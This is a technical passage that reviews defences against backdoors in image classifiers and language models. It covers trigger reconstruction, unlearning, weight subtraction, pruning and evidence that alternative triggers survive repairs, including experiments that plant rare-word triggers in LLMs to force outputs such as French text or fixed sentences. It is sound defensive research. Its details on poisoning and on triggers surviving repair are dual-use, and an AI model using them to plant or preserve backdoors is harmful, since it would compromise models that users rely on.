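To find the backdoor's target class, the method fits an adapter towards each class in turn. If the network already has a shortcut to a class, the adapter should need only a small change, aligned with the existing weights *W*. The score for each class is the change's alignment with *W* minus the change's relative size, after both measures are put on a common scale.

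The defender does this twice, once with clean images of the class and once with synthetic images produced from the network. If both versions point to the same class, the defender repairs only that class. If they disagree, the defender considers a small group of classes. In 89 networks backdoored with BadNets, Blend or WaNet, the two versions agreed 69.7% of the time, and the class they agreed on was correct in 98.4% of those cases. When they disagreed, the group contained the true target in only 63.0% of cases.

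The next step uses the same mask-and-pattern search as Neural Cleanse, but only for the suspected classes. If the search finds a compact mask, the defender trains a rank-8 adapter on correctly labeled images stamped with the reconstructed trigger, together with unstamped images. If the mask is large and diffuse, the defender treats the reconstruction as failed and briefly fine-tunes on clean images instead. The adapter training therefore depends on reconstructing the trigger as a small patch, and other triggers get only ordinary fine-tuning. The search found a compact mask in about 71% of the tested settings.

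The table gives the results over four data sets for networks whose target Arazzi and Nocera had identified correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Repair | Mean ASR | Median ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 19.9 | 9.7 | 78.2 |
| ANP | 32.2 | 9.3 | 76.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 32.6 | 12.8 | 72.6 |
| Attention distillation | 12.7 | 9.8 | 64.5 |
| I-BAU | 8.3 | 5.6 | 54.6 |

The adapter preserved the most accuracy, but its mean ASR of 19.9% is high given that the defender already knows the target. Some of the worst results came from BadNets, even though its patch should suit the mask search best. After repair, the mean ASR for BadNets was 46.1% on CIFAR-100 and 7.2% on GTSRB. I-BAU lost far more accuracy here than the small losses in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, so its settings may have suited these networks poorly.

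The method has a clearer advantage when there is no backdoor to remove. Arazzi and Nocera ran it on 48 clean networks, and it correctly left 75% of them unchanged. Accuracy on the rest fell by an average of 2.7 points and at most 4.7. I-BAU and attention distillation reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 networks by between 20 and 31 points on average.

Finding the target became much harder when the attacker poisoned less data. On CIFAR-10, the candidate classes included the target for 96% of networks at a 20% poisoning rate, but only 42% at 1%.

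One step in Arazzi and Nocera's method conflicts with the setting they describe, because it relies on the ASR, which a real defender can't measure. When several classes remain under suspicion, they repair each in turn and keep the repair that sharply lowers the ASR. On a ResNet-18 with the clean-label Narcissus backdoor, this identified the true target among four candidates, because repairing it lowered the ASR by 54 points and repairing the others had no effect. A real defender could test the reconstructed trigger instead, but that would show only that the network now ignores the reconstruction.

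### Unlearning over a distribution of text triggers

Gradient ascent, the repair used in BAERASER, can move a backdoor to another label. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains this with the gradient of the classification loss. On a triggered input, raising the loss for the target label lowers that label's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and raises every other label's score in proportion to that other label's probability.

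If the target has a probability of 0.90 and two other classes have 0.08 and 0.02, one step changes their scores in the ratio −0.10 : 0.08 : 0.02. Most of the increase goes to the class already in second place, whether or not it is correct. The ASR can then fall to zero while the trigger still causes errors, as happened in some of SAU's VGG-19 networks.

Their method, TICU, trains the network to respond in the same way with and without a trigger. For each clean text *x*, the defender samples a trigger and inserts it to make *x*ᵗ, for example by adding the rare word "cf" to a film review. The loss is

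*L*(*x*, *y*) + [KL(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*ᵗ)) + KL(*f*(*x*ᵗ), *f*(*x*))] + 0.1 [1 − cos(*h*(*x*), *h*(*x*ᵗ))] + 0.05 ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The first term preserves accuracy on clean text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ, and the cosine term compares the internal representations *h*. The last term keeps the weights θ close to the backdoored network's weights θ₀.

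If the divergence in one direction is at most ε, the trigger can change the total probability of any group of classes by at most √(ε/2). For instance, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1. Chapagain and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed, because training lowers the divergence only for the triggers it samples.

TICU needs more information than most methods for repairing image models. In the experiments, a clustering method called CUBE first searches the poisoned training data for suspicious examples. The defender then estimates a distribution of triggers from words or phrases that are unusually common in those examples, or from their sentence structure. The defender doesn't need to be given the true trigger but does need the poisoned data and the right family of triggers. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how accurately CUBE found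 the poisoned examples, so they can't tell whether a failure came from detection or repair.

The TICU experiments covered five language models, three text-classification data sets and three attacks. BadNets inserted rare words, AddSent inserted a fixed phrase, and HiddenKiller rewrote the text in an unusual sentence structure. The main measure was the difference in accuracy on triggered text between the treated model and a model retrained on clean data alone. This difference was smaller with TICU than with the strongest competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations. For LLaMA-2 attacked with HiddenKiller on the film-review data, for example, it was 0.36 points after TICU and 12.10 after the best alternative.

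TICU did less well on the share of triggered texts from other classes that the model assigned to the target label, a measure closer to the ASR. It beat the strongest competitor in only 17 of the 45 combinations. Some backdoors also remained largely intact. On news articles with HiddenKiller, Mistral still gave the target label to 69.07% of triggered texts from other classes, and its accuracy on triggered text was 31.7 points below the retrained model's.

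In the ablation, removing the term that keeps the weights close to θ₀ did the most harm, which is unexpected because θ₀ contains the backdoor. For BadNets on news articles, removing it raised the share of triggered texts that Qwen2 gave the target label from 9.33% to 40.93%. Chapagain and colleagues think the term stabilises training and prevents the trigger from moving to another label.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

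Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, first strengthen the backdoor and then subtract the resulting change. They work with CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to text. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored weights θ₀ on triggered images labelled with the attacker's target, which gives new weights θ₁. The repaired weights are

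θ₀ − α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where α controls how much to subtract. If θ₀ contains separate directions for the normal task and the backdoor, this should remove the backdoor without much effect on clean accuracy.

With the true trigger and 2,000 triggered examples, the method left an ASR of at most 1.96% in nine combinations of attack and data set. The repaired models kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy. Abdelraheem and colleagues then took the direction learned from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and subtracted it from models trained on other data. For BadNets, this lowered the ASR on the scene-recognition set SUN397 from 91.20% to 0.99%, even though the backdoor had a different target label. The direction therefore seems to capture the network's response to the trigger more than the trigger's link to one label. The transfer worked less well for Blend, where accuracy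 fell from 74.81% to 62.91%.

The method can also use a reconstructed trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues obtained one with DECREE, which searches for a small patch that gives all images stamped with it similar internal representations. DECREE doesn't need a list of labels, so it suits models like CLIP. They then identified the target label from the model's outputs on stamped images.

Like Neural Cleanse, DECREE judges a model by the size of the reconstructed patch, but it compares the patch with one from a clean model instead of comparing patches across labels. On the smaller CLIP model, the patch was 14.74% of the maximum size for the clean version, and 2.12%, 4.45% and 9.23% for the versions backdoored with BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Abdelraheem and colleagues describe the backdoored models' patches as an order of magnitude smaller, but the WaNet patch was only about a third smaller than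 the clean one.

The next table compares repairs that use the true trigger, with 1,500 triggered examples, to repairs that use the reconstructed one. It gives the ASR as a percentage, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| CLIP model and attack | Before | True trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, BadNets | 84.48 (61.69) | 0.38 (59.28) | 0.33 (60.29) |
| Smaller, Blend | 99.67 (61.39) | 0.09 (60.46) | 0.90 (55.56) |
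| Smaller, WaNet | 93.12 (61.32) | 0.05 (60.14) | 0.64 (56.85) |
| Larger, BadNets | 99.93 (74.89) | 0.14 (74.16) | 15.28 (74.26) |
| Larger, Blend | 99.94 (74.76) | 0.19 (74.25) | 1.20 (73.68) |
| Larger, WaNet | 99.80 (74.76) | 0.19 (74.08) | 0.00 (74.42) |

The reconstructed trigger worked nearly as well as the true one in most cases, even though it is a small patch that looks nothing like Blend's noise or WaNet's warp. It could not be used to repair models attacked with BadCLIP, which uses an optimised patch and which DECREE doesn't detect. But subtraction with the true trigger lowered BadCLIP's ASR on the larger model from 99.97% to 0.14%.

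A defender can follow the stopping rule without the true trigger. They increase α until the reconstructed trigger no longer works, then continue for about ten more steps unless clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the true trigger's ASR was still falling after the reconstructed trigger had stopped working, so the extra steps help.

Subtraction was also more stable than gradient ascent. With reconstructed triggers on the smaller model, gradient ascent left an ASR of 76.40% on Blend and 35.67% on WaNet, and longer training often sharply reduced accuracy. These experiments don't compare subtraction with ordinary trigger unlearning, which would use the same triggered images with their correct labels, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from subtracting a direction and how much from having a good trigger.

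## When the reconstructed trigger is not the true one

A defender can confirm that a reconstructed trigger works by stamping it on clean images and checking that the model gives them the target label. A trigger that passes this test may still not resemble the one the attacker used. Unlearning the reconstructed trigger helps only if it also stops the true trigger from working.

### Why a successful search can find another pattern

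A backdoored network usually responds to many patterns besides the one it was trained on. Qiao and colleagues, who recover a distribution of triggers instead of a single one, planted a 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and repeated the reconstruction from different random starts. The reconstructed triggers varied widely and formed a continuous set, and many had a higher ASR than the trigger used in training. A network trained with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns between the two. A search that returns a single pattern therefore finds only one of many that work, and which one it finds depends partly on the random start.

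The size penalty can also lead the search away from the true trigger. Neural Cleanse can represent a Blend trigger exactly, for example, with a mask of 0.2 at every pixel and the attacker's picture as the pattern. On CIFAR-10 that mask has a size of 0.2 × 1,024 = 204.8. At λ = 0.01 its penalty is 2.05, compared with 0.09 for a 3×3 patch. If any small patch also produces the target label, the search will select the patch. Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse's reconstructions looked like the true triggers for BadNets but not for the Trojan attacks. The reconstructed triggers were more compact than the true ones, although both activated similar neurons.

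Other triggers lie outside the search space. A single mask and pattern can't reproduce WaNet's warp, because the warp's effect on a pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels. They also can't reproduce input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image. In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues add that a preference for small triggers makes no sense for attacks that change every pixel. The search may still return a pattern that works on these networks, but that pattern can't be the true trigger.

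### What unlearning the found pattern should do

The reconstructed trigger may contain only part of the true one. Suppose an attack succeeds when it adds more than 8 to the target label's score, and each half of the attacker's patch adds 10. Because the search penalises size, it tends to return only one half. Unlearning can reduce that half's effect to zero, but if the network detects the halves separately, the other half still adds 10 and the attack still works. If each half added only 5, the search would have to recover both. Partial recovery is therefore most likely when the trigger has redundant parts, which is also when unlearning one part helps least.

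An alternative trigger looks different from the true one but produces the target label by activating the same backdoor neurons. Unlearning it disables both triggers if training weakens the connection from those neurons to the target label. If the network instead learns to stop the alternative trigger from activating those neurons, the true trigger can still activate them. The loss on the alternative trigger is low in both cases, so the defender can't use it to determine which change the network has learned.

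An ordinary adversarial pattern produces the target label without using the backdoor. For example, Neural Cleanse can find an aeroplane shape for the plane label, and a clean network may respond to that shape too. Unlearning such a pattern does not specifically train the network to ignore the true trigger. If the ASR falls anyway, the likely cause is the fine-tuning on clean images that accompanies unlearning. Unlearning the aeroplane shape may also make the network worse at recognising real planes.

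All three kinds of pattern can have an ASR near 100% before the repair, so a high ASR doesn't distinguish them. Researchers who planted the backdoor can at least measure how well the true trigger works after unlearning the found pattern.

### Unlearning one pattern or many

Qiao and colleagues made this measurement for 51 black-and-white 3×3 triggers, which represent all 512 possible patterns if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same. They trained a separate ResNet-18 for each trigger, placing it at random positions on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Every trigger had an ASR of at least 92.3%. They then reconstructed a single trigger, unlearned it and tested the true one, ten times per network. The remaining ASR ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. It was low every time for some triggers, but for others it depended heavily on which pattern the search had found.

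Their remedy is to unlearn samples from a generator network, which turns random noise *z* into patches *G*(*z*) and trains on the loss

max(0, β − *F*(*G*(*z*))) − α*I*.

*F* is the target label's probability on stamped images, and *I* estimates how varied the patches are. The first term raises *F* to the threshold β and has no effect above it, while the second encourages variety. With α = 0 the generator produced only a few patterns, and with α = 10 it produced many that didn't work well. Qiao and colleagues used α = 0.1. They trained separate generators for several values of β because a generator trained with a high β covers only the strongest triggers.

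With β = 0.9, unlearning samples from the generator reduced the true trigger's ASR to a mean of 3.4% and a maximum of 5.9%. Unlearning the true trigger itself reduced the mean to 2.4%, so the generated samples worked almost as well. But the setting favoured the defender, who knew the trigger's size and how the attacker applied it, so the true trigger was always one of the patterns the generator could produce. The defender also had 8,000 clean images, and none of the triggers was a blend or a warp.

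The CLIP experiments with DECREE's small patches test this mismatch for blended triggers. Subtracting a weight change learned from such a patch lowered the true Blend trigger's ASR to about 1% (see the previous section). Abdelraheem and colleagues also used the patches for gradient ascent, which on the larger CLIP model left the true triggers with ASRs of 99.93% for Blend, 49.32% for BadNets and 0.00% for WaNet. Gradient ascent with the true triggers lowered all three ASRs to at most 0.02%, so the mismatch caused the failures on Blend and BadNets.

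How closely the reconstructed patch resembles the true trigger doesn't predict whether the repair works. The repair completely removed WaNet's backdoor, even though no patch can reproduce its warp, but BadNets kept half its ASR even though its trigger is a patch. The choice of repair also matters. On Blend, the same kind of reconstructed patch failed with gradient ascent but worked with subtraction.

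### Searching for alternative triggers after a repair

These experiments test the true trigger after a repair. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) test whether other triggers still work once the true one has failed. They planted BadNets, Blend, WaNet and input-aware backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, poisoning 5% or 10% of the training images.

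They first estimate the direction in which the true trigger moves the network's features. Let φ(*x*) be the 512 values that the network passes to its final classifier for an image *x*. They average these values over correctly classified clean images to get μ(clean), and over the same images with the true trigger to get μ(triggered). The backdoor direction is

*d* = (μ(triggered) − μ(clean)) / ‖μ(triggered) − μ(clean)‖₂.

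To check this direction, they moved the features of 100 clean images along *d* in a network with a BadNets backdoor. The target label's average probability rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance the trigger normally moves the features, and to nearly 100% after the full distance.

The feature-guided attack then searches for a perturbation δ of each image that maximises

−*L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *c*) + βφ(*x* + δ)·*d*,

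where *c* is the target label and β, now the weight of the feature term, is 1. The first part rewards a prediction of the target label, and the second rewards moving the features along *d*. The search takes 200 gradient steps and, in the main experiments, can change each pixel value by up to 32/255. It needs the true trigger to compute *d*, so researchers can use it to measure a repair but a real defender can't.

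Abad and colleagues applied the attack to CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks repaired with BAN, which fine-tunes under neuron noise, or with neural attention distillation. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, of the true and alternative triggers.

| Attack | BAN: true trigger | BAN: alternative triggers | Distillation: true trigger | Distillation: alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
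| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

The true trigger's success rate falls to 8–21% after BAN and 7–10% after distillation, while the alternative triggers reach 74–87% and 63–85% respectively. The paper's introduction reports that the alternative triggers' success rate after defences is above 90%, which is higher than any figure in this table. It is also unclear which perturbation limit applies to these results, because the main text gives 32/255 but the appendix gives a default of 8/255.

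### Two unlearning tests

Abad and colleagues also gave the defender the true trigger. They fine-tuned the networks for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the trigger and their correct labels. The true trigger's ASR fell close to chance, except for input-aware backdoors, which this training didn't fully remove. Alternative triggers found before the repair often still worked afterwards. Searching again on the repaired network also produced strong attacks, some stronger than before.

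In the second test, they instead unlearned the perturbations that the feature-guided attack had found, then measured how well those alternative triggers still worked. In six of the eight CIFAR-10 combinations of attack and network, the ASR stayed above 95%. The exceptions were the two input-aware backdoors, at 17.76% on ResNet-18 and 75.80% on VGG-19.

The figures on other data sets were often much lower, but this doesn't mean unlearning worked better there. The table compares them with those from an ordinary targeted search on the ResNet-18 networks before any unlearning. That search has the same limit of 8/255 but doesn't use *d*. All figures are ASRs in per cent.

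| | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before | 98.18 | 96.99 | 99.07 | 22.34 |
| CIFAR-10, after unlearning | 97.70 | 95.73 | 99.28 | 17.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet, before | 34.49 | 91.50 | 50.56 | 10.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet, after unlearning | 36.54 | 89.84 | 53.18 | 10.88 |

The two searches differ, so small gaps mean little, but unlearning seems to have had almost no effect on either data set. This is probably because each perturbation was made for one image, and learning to ignore it may not help the network ignore another image's perturbation. I-BAU and SAU avoid this by searching for new perturbations as the weights change.

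According to the table's caption, the figures above 95% are for the alternative triggers, but Abad and colleagues discuss this test as if unlearning had failed to remove the true trigger. The tables don't include the true trigger's ASR after this repair, so the test doesn't show whether unlearning an alternative trigger disables the true one, which a defender with a mismatched reconstruction needs to know.

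### Do the perturbations use the backdoor?

These results show that a backdoor survived only if the perturbations work by activating it. Qiao and colleagues note that adversarial attacks affect all deep networks, poisoned or not. Shafahi and colleagues made a clean network fail on most images with a single shared perturbation of at most 8/255. The feature-guided attack can use a limit four times as large and fit a separate perturbation to each image, so it may well reach any chosen label in a clean network too.

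Abad and colleagues don't run the obvious control, which is the same search on clean networks before and after the same repairs. They test clean networks only by stamping the attackers' original triggers on images, which produces the target label about as often as chance (10% on CIFAR-10). This shows that the original triggers depend on a backdoor, but it doesn't show that the perturbations found by the search do. They could also have aimed the search at other labels in the backdoored networks. If the search reached "frog" as easily as the attacker's "plane", the backdoor would probably not explain its success.

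Abad and colleagues recognise that an ordinary targeted search may find shortcuts unrelated to the backdoor, and they argue that following *d* rules these out. Their definition of the backdoor region weakens this argument. The region consists of all features that the final classifier assigns to the target label, so it includes the features of real planes and of every successful adversarial example.

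The direction *d* isn't specific to the backdoor either. Abad and colleagues show that moving along *d* raises the target label's score strongly and the other scores very little. A perturbation that makes the network see a frog as more like a plane also raises that score, so it tends to move the features along *d* even without using the backdoor. This also limits what the test on 100 images shows, since moving from ordinary images toward real planes should raise the plane probability in much the same way. The search also favors perturbations that follow *d*, so the close alignment of its result with *d* is not independent evidence.

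Some of the reported figures suggest that the search exploits more than the backdoor. Among the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks before repair, WaNet had the weakest backdoor, with an ASR of 60.29%, yet the feature-guided attack succeeded on 100% of images. The input-aware backdoor was much stronger, with an ASR of 88.32%, but the feature-guided attack had its lowest success rate on that network, 92.36%.

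Abad and colleagues also ran an untargeted search, which accepts any wrong label. The target label was among those the search produced least often, accounting for 1.03% of predictions on the WaNet network. They conclude that the backdoor region is far from most images. Another possibility is that perturbations of this size usually don't involve the backdoor.

The experiments show that the repaired networks are still easy to push toward the target label. But without the clean-network control, they don't show how much of this weakness comes from the backdoor.

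### Alternative triggers that fail on clean networks

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) make a stronger case for alternative triggers in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They looked for one patch that works on many images and ran the control on clean networks.

One method first makes the suspect network less sensitive to small changes. It adds random noise to many copies of each image, removes the noise with a denoiser and takes the most common prediction. Adversarial examples for this smoothed network need larger changes, which are easier for a person to interpret. In backdoored networks, these examples often contain dense spots of colour related to the trigger. A person then crops one of these spots, or copies its colour, to make a 30×30 patch and pastes it onto other images.

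In a five-class ImageNet network with a BadNets backdoor, the best patch had an ASR of 89.20%, compared with 72.60% for the attacker's trigger. In another network, the attacker's trigger was black and white, like the pandas in the training images, and left no obvious spots. Two noisy patches cropped from the adversarial examples looked nothing like this trigger but had ASRs of 88.60% and 83.00%, compared with 75.80% for the trigger.

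Sun and colleagues then asked five people unfamiliar with backdoor attacks to use the method on a public set of clean and backdoored networks. The participants' patches had an average ASR of 97% on backdoored networks and 6% on clean ones. This difference shows that the poisoning created the weakness, something the perturbation experiments cannot show.

Abad and colleagues didn't repair the networks or compare internal features, so their patches may not work through the same internal features as the true trigger, and there is no evidence that the patches still work after a repair. Searching for shared patches in repaired networks, and in clean networks given the same treatment, would be more decisive. They say that a single perturbation effective across many images and models would be the strongest evidence, and leave the search for one to future work.

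Trigger distributions also may not scale well. In the same study, Sun and colleagues used Qiao and colleagues' generator on BadNets networks with 30×30 triggers, and its patches reached an ASR of only 65.29% with two classes and 43.60% with five. They didn't test unlearning with these patches, but a distribution that misses the strongest triggers is less likely to cover the true one.

### When unlearning one trigger suppresses another

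Abad and colleagues conclude that defences should remove the backdoor region in feature space instead of unlearning pixel patterns. The latent-change repair by Iwahana and colleagues is one attempt to do this. ASRs were low after the repair, which is direct evidence that feature-level unlearning can generalise to the true trigger. Abad and colleagues didn't test this repair, so it is unknown whether their search would succeed on a model repaired this way.

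*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled test of whether unlearning one trigger affects another, using six language models with eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words that caused one of eight behaviors: switching to French, switching to German, writing positive text, writing negative text, writing in upper case, writing in lower case, outputting "MY NAME IS BOB", or outputting "MY NAME IS ALICE".

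The researchers removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training steps on ordinary text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Control training on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the transfer. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

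To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and feed-forward block when the input contained a given trigger. They then compared two removals by adding up the absolute differences between these changes. Suppose that removing the French backdoor changes three components by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A removal that changes them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 is at a distance of 0.2, and one that changes them by 0, 0.1 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.6. The first would be more likely to suppress the French backdoor as well.

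In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. This supports the idea that unlearning a different trigger works when it changes the model in nearly the same way as unlearning the true one. But the correlation includes many steps from the same training runs, and every run starts with a large distance and a high ASR, which probably makes the relationship look stronger. The distance also depends only on the size of each component's change, so it can be small even if two removals change the components in different directions.

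Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant extra backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of suppressing an unknown one too. Their tests on the Gaperon models give this some support. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which they had added later, also reduced the ASR of the French and German backdoors, which date from the original pretraining. But the defender can't measure the distance to an unknown trigger's removal, so they wouldn't know which backdoors to plant. All the triggers in these experiments were also three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore only that form, and a trigger of another form might not be affected.

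## How much clean data a repair needs

A repair uses correctly labeled clean images to preserve accuracy, because the loss on them rises when the repair damages a useful feature. ANP, I-BAU and SAU also use clean images as inputs when searching for a harmful perturbation. Finally, the defender measures accuracy on clean images to choose a threshold or decide when to stop.

As the clean set shrinks, the first thing to become difficult is choosing when to stop the repair. If a network's true accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 5,000 held-out images has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The error rises to 1.3 points with 500 images and 4.2 with 50. RNP's rule of pruning until accuracy has dropped by about two points is hardly usable with 50 images, because each image accounts for two points.

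### ANP and I-BAU with fewer images

Wu and Wang repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with clean sets of three sizes. The table shows averages over their six attacks, with ASR in per cent and accuracy loss in percentage points. Fine-tuning uses the standard learning rate.

| Clean images | ANP: ASR | ANP: accuracy loss | Fine-tuning: ASR | Fine-tuning: accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 2.09 | 6.94 |
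| 500 | 1.15 | 1.47 | 12.36 | 3.53 |
| 50 | 2.08 | 6.46 | 43.56 | 5.06 |

With fewer images, ANP still removes the backdoor but loses accuracy, while fine-tuning increasingly leaves the backdoor in place. Wu and Wang suggest that a network can easily overfit a few images while keeping most of its original behaviour, including the backdoor.

These averages are somewhat uncertain because results varied between runs. With 50 images, ANP left an average ASR of 5.70% on Blend, with a standard deviation of 8.87 over five runs. Since an ASR can't be negative, at least one run must have ended above 15%.

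ANP probably works better partly because it fits only one mask per neuron instead of refitting every weight. But 50 images probably don't activate every useful neuron, so ANP prunes some that are needed for other images.

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU with different amounts of clean data against one attack, the Trojan watermark, on their small VGG network. Accuracy before the repair was 84.92%.

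| Clean images | Clean accuracy after I-BAU (%) | ASR after I-BAU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 82.21 | 6.96 |
| 500 | 80.07 | 5.20 |
| 100 | 76.9 | 4.00 |

Accuracy again falls with less data. ASR falls too, but that doesn't mean the repair improves. As in the test with 5,000 images, an ASR below the 10% benchmark suggests that the network has learned to avoid the target label. Still, I-BAU did much better than the alternatives at 100 images, where Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning left an ASR of at least 97% and attention distillation reduced accuracy to 36%.

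Chai and Chen got a different result for I-BAU. Their table for a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gives the ASR in per cent, with clean accuracy in parentheses. Before repair, the network had an ASR of 97.90% and a clean accuracy of 87.83%. An ASR of about 10% is again the ideal. AWM, adversarial weight masking, is their own method.

| Clean images | ANP | I-BAU | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
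| 5,000 | 10.18 (85.56) | 11.26 (86.41) | 10.46 (86.94) |
| 500 | 11.15 (83.39) | 35.61 (84.88) | 12.11 (83.56) |
| 100 | 11.42 (81.48) | 97.82 (78.80) | 11.10 (83.57) |
| 50 | 11.21 (81.09) | 98.92 (73.84) | 11.42 (80.46) |
| 10 | 32.83 (60.35) | 97.33 (60.18) | 8.98 (76.46) |

I-BAU lost accuracy here and no longer removed the backdoor. The closest match to Zeng and colleagues' test is the small VGG network with the Trojan watermark. There, I-BAU left an ASR of 30.25% with 100 images, at an accuracy of 81.02%. The higher accuracy suggests Chai and Chen may have stopped the repair earlier. They also poisoned 5% of the training data instead of 20%.

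ANP also had failures that more data didn't fix. On ResNet-18 with the Trojan watermark, it left an ASR of 38.48% with 5,000 images.

### Adversarial weight masking with one image per class

Chai and Chen designed AWM to work with as little as one image per class, which is ten images on CIFAR-10. It combines ANP's masks with a shared image perturbation like I-BAU's, but gives every individual weight its own mask. The objective is

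min over **m** ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ of α *L*(*f*(*x*; **m** ⊙ θ), *y*) + β max over ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ of *L*(*f*(*x* + Δ; **m** ⊙ θ), *y*) + γ‖**m**‖₁.

Here θ holds the *d* weights, **m** holds their masks, and Δ is the perturbation added to every image. τ limits the sum of the absolute changes in Δ. The last term favours small masks, so the repair weakens suspicious weights more strongly. With the published settings, AWM runs as follows.

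1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Set Δ to zero and take ten gradient steps that raise the loss on the perturbed images.
3. If Δ exceeds the bound of 1,000, scale it down.
4. Hold Δ fixed and take ten steps on the masks to lower the full objective, with α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and γ = 10⁻⁸. Clip the masks to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 rounds, then multiply each weight by its mask.

The printed algorithm has the signs of both gradient steps reversed, but the objective makes the intended directions clear.

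AWM never rounds its masks, so the defender doesn't have to choose a pruning threshold. It can also weaken the connections in a hybrid neuron that respond to the trigger and keep the others. Chai and Chen found that bounds on Δ from 50 to 1,000 worked, and they recommend choosing a small one. For comparison, the true Trojan watermark has a size of about 115, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values.

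AWM's results show that having few parameters can't be the only reason masks need little data. On ResNet-18, AWM fit roughly 11 million masks to ten images and kept more accuracy than ANP did with 4,810 masks. Masks probably also need little data because they can only shrink weights, whereas fine-tuning can enlarge them or reverse their sign.

Using ten images, Chai and Chen added the parts of AWM to ANP one at a time, with results averaged over five attacks on ResNet-18.

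| Version | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 36.5 | 60.5 |
| Masks and perturbations on individual weights | 12.4 | 66.8 |
| Masks on weights, perturbation on images | 11.8 | 75.7 |
| Full AWM, with the penalty on mask size | 9.8 | 75.1 |

They had introduced weight masks mainly to help small networks, and had added the search for an image perturbation to cope with scarce data. In this test the network was large, but the weight masks still accounted for most of the fall in attack success rate, while the image search mainly preserved accuracy.

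Full AWM still lowered accuracy by about 13 points from a starting level near 88%. On GTSRB, where one image per class gives the defender 43 images, it kept accuracy above 93% on all the single-target attacks. Chai and Chen count a removal as successful only if the ASR is below 1.5 times chance, or about 3.5%. The ASR after AWM exceeded this threshold in eight of the 12 one-shot tests, with a maximum of 7.18%, although they write that AWM removed every backdoor in that setting. AWM's clearest failure was on the ℓ₀ invisible trigger with the small VGG network, where it left an ASR of 20.54% with 500 images and 45.36% with 50.

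Other methods also aim to depend less on the size of the clean set. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports that, for three attacks, its method reduced the attack success rate by nearly the same amount with clean sets of different sizes, and that smaller sets did not lower clean accuracy. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) describes a method that prunes a few neurons using only a few images, or none.

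### Pruning sensitive channels without any data

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, repair a network using only its weights. They reason that a trigger changes an image slightly but the output greatly, so the channels that detect it should be unusually sensitive to changes in the image. They measure this sensitivity with the channel's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of a change in the channel's output to the change in the image that causes it.

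Computing this constant exactly is impractical, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel *k* in layer *l*,

sensitivity ≤ ‖**w**ₖ‖₂ × σ(*W*₁) × … × σ(*W*ₗ₋₁).

The vector **w**ₖ holds the channel's weights, and σ(*W*) is the spectral norm of an earlier layer, the largest factor by which that layer can stretch an input. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so it adds no factor. If two earlier layers can stretch an input by factors of at most 2 and 3, and the channel's weights have length 1.5, the channel's output can change by at most nine times the change in the image.

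All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender only needs to compare the channels' own weights. Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP) makes this comparison in four steps.

1. Merge each batch normalisation with the convolution before it. In a finished network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed factor, its learned scale divided by its stored standard deviation.
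2. Rearrange each channel's merged weights into a matrix and calculate its spectral norm. This approximates the exact value, which would require a much larger matrix.
3. Find the mean μ and standard deviation *s* of these values within each layer.
4. Prune every channel whose value exceeds μ + *us*. Zheng and colleagues use *u* = 3 on CIFAR-10 and *u* = 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

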